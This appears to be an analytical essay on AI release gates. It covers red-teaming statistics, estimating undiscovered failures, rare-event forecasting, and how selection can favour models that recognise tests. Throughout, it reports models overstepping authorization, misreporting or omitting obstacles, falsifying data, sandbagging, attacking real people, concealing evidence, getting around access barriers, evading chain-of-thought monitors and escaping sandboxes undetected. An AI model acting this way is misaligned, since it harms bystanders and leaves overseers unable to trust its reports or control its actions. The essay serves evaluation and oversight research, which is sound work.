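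Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported Jain as saying that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorized and the other on accurately reporting what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called this a potentially dangerous combination. A model that oversteps can be corrected if it reports what it did, but it is much harder to catch if it hides it.

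A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. That may have made the company stricter than usual, so the cancellation doesn't show how it would treat a similar decline under normal circumstances. OpenAI continued with other models in the series. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

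GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it changed the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before release. Mowshowitz considers this a partial fix.

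Both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measure of honest reporting, and OpenAI released only GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't establish that OpenAI lowered its standards, because GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse at staying within its authorization, and its decline in honesty may have been larger. The alignment comparisons in Mowshowitz's summary are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. To judge that, an outsider would need scores for all three models on the same version of each test. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations 19 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch and published new scores for that model so that it could still serve as a baseline.

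If GPT-6.2 Astra was a repaired version of its cancelled predecessor, its results on the two evaluations that model failed need careful interpretation, because the repairs may work only on those tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond the tests that exposed the problem.

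Others object to using the incumbent as the standard at all. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned", so matching it did little to reassure him. He also expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean developers are falling behind. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the GPT-6.1 decision to a carmaker deciding what to do about a car whose brakes sometimes fail, where nobody would ask whether the previous model's brakes failed just as often.

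That argument favors a fixed threshold, at least for serious failures. But a threshold for honesty is hard to set when no model reports its work perfectly. Comparing a new model with the incumbent can at least catch a sudden decline, as it apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though it is less suited to catching a slow one. If OpenAI judges its next model only against GPT-6.2 Astra, the higher rate of omitted obstacles becomes the baseline, and a further small increase might pass. A single increase doesn't establish a trend, but keeping GPT-6 Astra in the comparison would show whether one develops.

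## What do successive rounds of red-teaming remove, and what do they leave?

Red-teamers search for failures, and the developer fixes what they find before the next round. Automated programs often go first because they can make many attempts quickly. Specialists and outside testers then look for what the programs missed, and regression tests check that old failures have not returned. The finished model should have fewer failures, but those that remain are the ones these testers were least likely to find.

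GPT-6 Astra went through most of these steps. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, just to run Astra. The reruns showed no material regressions and the variations produced no working exploits on the benchmark, but the searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards, with more information than ordinary users have. None found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact.

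### What does a clean result rule out?

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of exposing a failure, testers who make *n* attempts find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If red-teamers make 300 attempts and find no failures, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about three divided by the number of attempts. At a 1% rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

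Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. That result is nearly 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

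Apollo Research's tests of Astra show how much the number of attempts matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The rule assumes independent attempts, but red-team prompts often come in families of similar wordings. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 and results within a family had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, so the upper bound would rise to roughly 2%.

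Published results often omit information readers need to apply the rule. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the card how often a single answer was harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers also count different things. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task, while in another, Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each.

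For human red-teamers, the number of prompts is usually the wrong count. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning. On that basis, Astra's four outside companies ran four trials. Even if they worked independently, four clean results are compatible with a 53% chance that another similar company would succeed. (The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

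A few trials can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds shift towards "acceptable" by 9 to 1. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, failing to break one shifts the odds by only 1.5 to 1. To measure a team's skill, a developer can have it attack a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

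### A pass depends on how hard the attackers try

A model that fails on 0.1% of attempts has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without failing. The table gives this chance for other failure rates and numbers of attempts.

| Failure rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
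| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 100 attempts, the two safer models usually both pass, even though one fails ten times as often as the other. With 10,000 attempts, the model that fails 0.1% of the time almost never passes. Passing red-teaming therefore means little unless the number of attempts is known, and a developer comparing candidates needs to test each with the same number.

An attack success rate measured with one number of attempts isn't enough to predict the rate with another. Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra with 15 attempts per scenario. With 100 attempts, the rate would rise to about 45% if every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, but it would stay at 8.5% if Astra always failed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. OpenAI reports success rates for several attempt limits in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, which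 shows how quickly the defence weakens as attempts increase.

Repeating a request can be enough to expose a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

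The number of samples per request also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when few samples were drawn, but to more of them beyond about 1,000 samples per request. A gate that kept the safer-looking model would have kept Llama after a small test and Qwen after a large one.

### Estimating how many failures nobody found

When two teams test the same model independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) explains it with frogs in a pond and proposes using it for security flaws in software.

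Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the failures, its 30 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common

The teams found 58 different failures between them, so about 42 remain unfound, but this figure is rough. With the usual correction for small samples, the estimated total is 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129, so anywhere from about 7 to 71 failures could remain.

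That interval assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both teams tend to find the easy ones, and the large overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. For example, a model might have 60 easy failures that each team has a 50% chance of finding, and 240 hard ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team would find 42 failures, and the two teams would have 15.6 in common. The formula would give a total of about 113, when the true number is 300.

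According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. They have run into this problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimation and proposed a correction based partly on past experience. Another remedy, which Geer takes from earlier research, is to group failures by difficulty and estimate each group separately. This works only if every group contains some failures that more than one tester found.

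The estimate may show no sign of the error. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In one simulation, two logs became a fifth more likely to lose the actions that a third record could not capture. The 95% interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, but was barely wider than before.

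Theodoro also found that matching records by what an action did, rather than by an exact identifier, could make the estimate fail. In one environment, this reduced the share of intervals containing the true count from 95% to 40%. Red-teamers face a similar difficulty because two different prompts may expose the same weakness. In the first example, the estimated total would double to 200 if a stricter reviewer counted only six matches, and drop to 60 if a looser one counted 20.

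The estimate can also be too high. If one team specializes in biology and the other in hacking, they will find few of the same problems, however thorough they are.

The method doesn't work if the developer repairs the model between teams. Once the first team's 40 failures are fixed, the second team can't find them again, so the overlap is zero and the formula has no answer. For this reason, *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a software version in which the first team's finds stay unfixed until the second team has looked. OpenAI tracked and repaired problems throughout its outside testing, an approach that fixes dangerous flaws sooner. A developer could fix flaws early and still use the method by repairing one copy of the model and giving the second team an unrepaired copy.

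Geer describes an alternative, removal–capture, for cases where each failure found is removed before the next search. Suppose the first team finds 40 failures, the developer repairs them, and a second search with equal effort finds 30. Since the second search found a quarter fewer, the first probably removed a quarter of the total. That implies there were 160 failures originally and 90 are left after both sets of repairs. This method also assumes that repairs create no new failures and remove only the ones found. If a repair also removes similar failures that nobody had found, the second team finds fewer, and the formula overestimates how thorough the first search was.

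### What do repairs leave behind?

The table uses the earlier example of 60 easy failures and 240 hard ones to show how repairs change what remains. Each round has the same chance as before of finding each failure, and the developer repairs everything found.

| Round | Failures found | Failures left | Share of those left that are hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 258 | 88% |
| 2 | 26 | 232 | 94% |
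| 3 | 18 | 213 | 96% |
| 4 | 14 | 199 | 98% |

Over four rounds, the number of new failures found per round falls by two-thirds, but the number remaining falls by only a third from the original 300. A developer who tracked only the new failures could easily think the work was nearly done.

A failure that is hard for these testers to find may be common in real use, because users ask for different things. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The user queries were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Still, another round may find more if it is run by a team with different methods rather than by the same team.

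A repair may also remove failures that nobody has found yet. If training fixes the weakness behind a jailbreak, many similar jailbreaks will stop working too, but they will still work if the model only learns to refuse the prompts that testers reported. The model passes regression tests in either case, so the developer needs to test it with attacks that weren't used in the repair to find out which happened.

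A held-out attacker tests whether a model's training works against attackers it didn't learn from. One such attacker wrote half of Astra's fixed jailbreaks in each of five categories of harm. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of all the prompts, depending on the category. OpenAI didn't report the held-out half separately, but even if every failure came from that half, Astra would have refused at least 83% of those prompts in each category. Its training therefore worked well against an attacker it hadn't learned from. Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training.

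Generalization had limits, since OpenAI's searches still found new jailbreaks. It was also uneven in two tests of obedience to restrictions, which OpenAI built after Astra's training had ended. In one, after a second model blocked a command, Astra never tried to get around the decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the other, which involved barriers such as access-denied errors, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't prove that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Kaur recommends that developers publish the gap between results on known and new attacks, which would show how far each repair generalizes.

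### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Even a large red-team exercise makes far fewer attempts than a popular model's users do. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release. To forecast them, researchers estimate how likely each prompt is to cause a failure, even if it hasn't caused one yet.

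Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the riskiest prompts often follow a regular pattern. Let *p*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, it roughly follows

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For example, suppose *p*(100) is one in a million and *p*(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Each further tenfold increase in *n* should shrink it by the same factor, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for *p*(10,000) and 1 in 60 for *p*(100,000). None of the 1,000 prompts may have produced a single bad answer, but the forecast would still warn of trouble in a larger release.

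In tests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most for a safety gate because they lead to false passes.

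Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a program can calculate without generating any answers. Real harmful answers vary, and sampling enough of them for each prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the unsafe version. If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's failure rate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

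With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even rarer outputs, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and proposes a way to score estimates that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

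The wording of a request can matter as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence about similar requests. But the researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to reliably forecast the highest risk among the other 70%.

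All these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The ten riskiest prompts determine the forecast, and a developer would also want to fix the model's responses to those prompts first. If the developer trains the model on them, the predicted risk on the old set could fall sharply even if most similar prompts remain just as dangerous, so the developer needs fresh prompts for the next forecast.

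## Do safety gates favour models that recognise tests?

Some flaws survive red-teaming because the testers never trigger them. Others may survive because the model recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. The model doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone. If some flawed candidates behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, a gate based on behaviour will let them through and stop the other flawed candidates.

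### What one gate does to the pool

Suppose 80% of candidates are sound, 15% are openly flawed, and 5% have a hidden flaw, meaning they misbehave in real use but not in tests. A safety gate stops 90% of the openly flawed candidates and passes all others. The table shows the result for 1,000 candidates.

| Kind of candidate | Before the gate | After the gate | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
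| Sound | 800 | 800 | 92.5% |
| Openly flawed | 150 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Hidden flaw | 50 | 50 | 5.8% |

The gate cuts the flawed share from 20% to 7.5%, so it is well worth having. But 77% of the flawed candidates that pass have hidden flaws, up from 25% before the gate. If the developer releases a flawed model, it will probably be one that did well in the tests.

The gate lowers the share of models with open flaws by 13.3 percentage points and raises the share with hidden flaws by 0.8 points. When the developer always releases one of the candidates that pass, the gate increases average harm only if a hidden flaw does more than 17 times as much damage as an open one. That is possible for some pairs of flaws. For example, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a flaw that appears only when nobody seems to be watching could last for months.

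Adding more gates of the same kind helps little. A second gate would cut the share of flawed models from 7.5% to 6.0%, and no number of extra gates could bring it below 5.9%.

These figures assume that a model with a hidden flaw recognises every test. If it instead recognises 95% of test runs and misbehaves in half of the rest, it misbehaves in 2.5% of runs and has only an 8% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without misbehaving. But if all 100 runs share a detail that gives the test away, the model may recognise every one.

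The argument also fails when suspecting a test makes a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A behavioral gate works against a model like this, because believing that nothing is real makes its results worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

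### Training against a test, choosing with it, or only reporting it

A developer can train a model against a test by penalizing whatever the test detects. It can also use the test to select among finished models, discarding those that fail, or report the result without changing anything.

MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that choosing is much safer than training. In the essay's example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains against the test, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, so only about 10% of the passing models will be aligned. If the developer instead tries ideas at random and discards every model that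 fails, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

(0.1 × 0.9) : (0.9 × 0.1) = 1 : 1

or 50%. This takes between five and six training runs on average.

MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you advertise the phrase and the prize on a poster, the first person to claim the money may have looked up the translation.

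Choosing among candidates exerts weaker pressure than training because it can only keep candidates that already exist. A gate that passes a share *p* of the candidates can multiply the share with any given trait by at most 1/*p*. In the three-group example, *p* is 0.865, so the share with hidden flaws can't rise above 5.8%. Training has no such limit because it changes the weights over thousands of steps in whatever direction reduces the penalty. If hiding a flaw is easier than removing it, training could turn all the openly flawed candidates into ones with hidden flaws.

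Retraining after a failure falls between choosing among models and training against the test. In MacDermott's example, each new attempt ignores the earlier results, so the developer is still only choosing. MacDermott acknowledges that in practice developers usually look at why a model failed and change the next version accordingly, but says this still overfits far less than training does. Even so, each change carries some information from the test into the next model, so after many rounds the developer is in effect training against the test slowly by hand.

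The next table shows how this could affect the 135 openly flawed candidates that the gate stopped, assuming every repaired model passes when it returns.

| What the developer does with them | Flawed share of passing models | Hidden share of the flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 7.5% | 77% |
| Repairs them, and all become sound | 6.5% | 77% |
| Repairs them, and half become sound while half learn to hide the flaw | 13% | 89% |
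| Repairs them, and all learn to hide the flaw | 20% | 92.5% |

In the last row, the gate only makes the flaws harder to find. A new candidate that passes has a 7.5% chance of being flawed, so repairing a failed candidate is safer only if fewer than 7.5% of repairs hide the flaw instead of fixing it. Retries at a noisy gate add another risk, because a flawed model may pass by luck.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that neither approach always wins. It starts from Bayes' rule:

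odds after passing = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training against a test can ruin the ratio in brackets, but it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. In MacDermott's example, suppose training made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. That would be better than the 50% from choosing and would take one training run instead of five or six. The reply suggests this could happen if training shapes a model's values early, before they become hard to change.

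The reply also points out that some tests may work better on early checkpoints, which are less able to get around them. That is a reason to put a safety gate early in training, although later training may change a model that has passed it.

Another objection in the reply is that attempts are not independent, because the same people with the same understanding produce all the ideas. Suppose, for example, it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes then ends up with an aligned one only 35% of the time. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is 19%, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work. The recommendation in the reply is therefore to use a good test to identify bad training ideas and drop them, instead of drawing from the same list again.

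MacDermott concedes that choosing between models helps little if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. MacDermott adds that a few decent, independent tests could be as good as one very good test. Two independent tests as good as the one in the earlier example would raise the aligned share from 50% to 90%. But if a misaligned model behaves well because it recognises tests, a second behavioural test will tend to miss it too, and so will add much less.

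*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* defends training against imperfect measures, arguing that it can help produce the desired behavior and citing the good conduct of current models as support. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) It lists as related work a study of lie detectors from the research group FAR. According to the study's title, lie detectors can induce either honesty or evasion.

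If a developer only reports a test's result, and doesn't use it to train or select the current model, then training and selection haven't distorted that result. But the test also doesn't stop any model from being deployed, and a developer that responds to a bad result when it builds the next model is no longer using the test only for reporting.

### How often do current models suspect a test?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

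Anthropic found a lower figure with a stricter measure, which counted a transcript only if Mythos 5.2's internal activity showed signs that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

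OpenAI's models show a less regular pattern. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, while GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. In an earlier round of testing, according to Forkast, Apollo found that the rate fell from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rounds are probably not comparable, because their figures for GPT-5.5 differ so much. OpenAI then found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course.

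A sound model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave no differently, so none of these figures shows that a model is hiding anything. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same whether or not it suspects one. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and complains that Anthropic measures how common test awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. It similarly considers metagaming harmless in itself, but says that a model needs it to get around monitoring and may not always write it down.

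The figures also don't show that selection caused the increase. In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, 3.4 times Sol's rate of 2.8%. If Astra's candidates had started with Sol's average rate, selection alone could have produced this increase only if OpenAI rejected at least 70% of them and those had almost no awareness. Training is a more likely cause. OpenAI reports that metagaming rose slightly during Astra's training, and a more capable model should also be better at spotting artificial scenarios. Selection may still have contributed, but an outsider would need awareness scores for the rejected candidates to measure its effect.

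### The dispute over Astra's alignment results

In June 2026, before Astra was public, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more concerned if later OpenAI models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's internal incidents already included attempts by a model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Astra did misbehave much less than Sol. When the near-impossible hacking problems included a honeypot, an off-limits system planted nearby, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated workplaces, the rate of unintended outcomes such as unauthorized payments fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

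Critics replied that a sudden drop to zero, in a test that Astra could probably recognise, was worrying in itself. The three-group example shows how both sides have a point. Suppose a sound model has a 70% chance of a perfect score, an openly flawed one has no chance, and one with a hidden flaw always gets one. Among the perfect scorers, 8% are flawed, compared with 20% of all candidates, so a perfect score is good news overall. But all of these flawed models have hidden flaws, so a perfect score also raises the chance of a hidden flaw from 5% to 8%.

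Some critics also suspected that OpenAI had trained away particular behaviors without fixing their cause. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its tests related to training. It had built the two tests in which a second model blocks a command or the software denies access after Astra's training ended. It had developed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident and had not created training tasks to target it. Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the honeypot was meant to show whether the effects of that training carried over.

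This rules out direct training on the two later tests. OpenAI may still have used any of the tests to choose between versions of Astra, which requires no further training, and Astra may have recognised them. The exclusion applies only to Astra, because OpenAI had all three tests available while developing GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI looked for test recognition directly by having a monitoring model read Astra's reasoning for signs of "oversight gaming", its term for when a model acts on its beliefs about grading in a way that undermines the result. Astra showed more of this than Sol on some tests and less on others. In the honeypot test, Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed. These results are weak evidence against the critics, because Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's. OpenAI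 says that results from runs with metagaming can be treated like those from a test the model saw in training.

Astra improved most in the most artificial settings. Misbehavior fell by 100% in the honeypot test and 82% in the simulated workplaces, and serious flags fell by 53% in the coding simulation. This pattern would appear if Astra recognised the artificial tests, but also if training works best on clear-cut violations. In AISI's own test, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets although it often considered that the setting might be simulated, which doesn't fit the idea that it behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

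Apollo said that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against alignment, given Astra's high awareness of being evaluated and the three days Apollo had for testing. There is a similar disagreement over Claude. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

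### Tests built from real work

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real use. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks is the largest published test of this kind for Astra. In each task, Astra and Sol wrote a new final turn for a real conversation that had involved at least one tool. Another model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

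To check the realism, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of original and simulated turns and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But Astra may be better than Sol at spotting the difference. Its reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, while the rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

Astra's stated awareness of being evaluated doesn't explain its better results. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Unspoken awareness could explain the whole difference only if Astra had recognised the simulation and held back in more than half of the cases where it would otherwise have seriously misbehaved.

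Another weakness of the flag count is that the monitoring model judged misbehavior from the chain of thought. If Astra writes down less of what would incriminate it, some of the fall could come from missed cases. But many of the flagged acts, such as deleting data or disabling a safeguard, would also be visible in the model's actions. The simulation also does not simply favor the newer model, since Astra drew more flags than Sol in two categories. These were searching for passwords and other credentials, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which rose from one case to five.

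OpenAI's staff also use the models differently from the public, and a single new turn can't show what a model would do over several days of work. METR argues that no traditional pre-release test can establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

If a hidden flaw passes every gate, the developer has to catch it by monitoring the model after release, which AISI found is also getting harder. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time, according to 凤凰网, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because the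 researchers requested these attempts, the escape rates measure the model's ability rather than its inclination. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

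## Which selection designs choose better?

Better selection designs reduce ordinary errors, such as losing a good candidate to a weak early test or believing a winner's inflated score. They can't stop a model whose flaw stays hidden in every test. Drug trials have used several of these designs for decades. Most require more test items or time, so a developer with a fixed budget can't apply them all in full.

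### Looser early cuts, and a second look at some rejects

The simplest way to lose fewer good candidates is to eliminate fewer candidates at the first test. When the test's reliability is 0.2, the best of 16 checkpoints survives a cut to eight about 80% of the time and a cut to ten about 88% of the time. But each extra survivor leaves fewer questions for the others in the next round.

Adding a round can also help. Bowden and Glimm (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean*, simulated "drop-the-losers" trials, which start with several treatments and drop the weakest partway through. One design tested each of five treatments on 120 patients and picked the best. Another tested each on 75 patients, kept three, and tested those three on 75 more patients each. Both used 600 patients to choose a treatment, but the second picked the truly best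 one clearly more often. When the trials started with only three treatments, the extra round made little difference.

A developer can estimate how well an early test predicts later results by running the later tests on a few rejected candidates, chosen at random. Loosening the cutoff isn't enough, because it adds only near misses, which are probably better than the typical reject. If two of eight rejects are retested, each gets a weight of four in the analysis so that the estimate covers the whole pool.

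This takes many selections because, at a reliability of 0.2, the eight survivors' true scores average only about 0.7 points higher than those of the eight rejects. If every retested checkpoint answers 800 new questions, that gap would be about 1.5 standard errors after ten selections and 2.6 after thirty. Random retesting is also slightly less likely than a looser cut to save the best checkpoint from elimination. Bringing back two random rejects keeps the best checkpoint in the running about 85% of the time, compared with 88% for keeping the checkpoints ranked ninth and tenth.

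### Pool the scores to choose, then report a fresh one

When a developer chooses among survivors, it should use their earlier scores as well as their new ones. If the first round had *n*₁ questions and the second had *n*₂, the natural combination is a weighted average:

pooled score = (*n*₁ × first score + *n*₂ × second score) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

A checkpoint that scores 74% on a first test of 500 questions and 71% on a second test of 2,000 has a pooled score of 71.6%. *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) describes this weighted average as the natural estimate for a two-stage drug trial. Pooling works only if both tests measure the same thing and nobody has retrained the checkpoint between them. If the first test is only loosely related to the second, it deserves less weight than its number of questions would give it.

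The pooled score is still too high on average, because the first round helped decide which models survived. Shrinking the winner's lead according to the reliability of the pooled score, as Smith and Winkler recommend, corrects this without extra questions. Under the usual normal assumptions, the correction still works after several cuts if the developer shrinks towards the average of the original pool, not the average of the survivors.

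The difficulty is that the developer has to estimate the reliability. If *e* is the standard error of each score, the usual estimate is

reliability ≈ 1 − *e*² / (variance of the observed scores)

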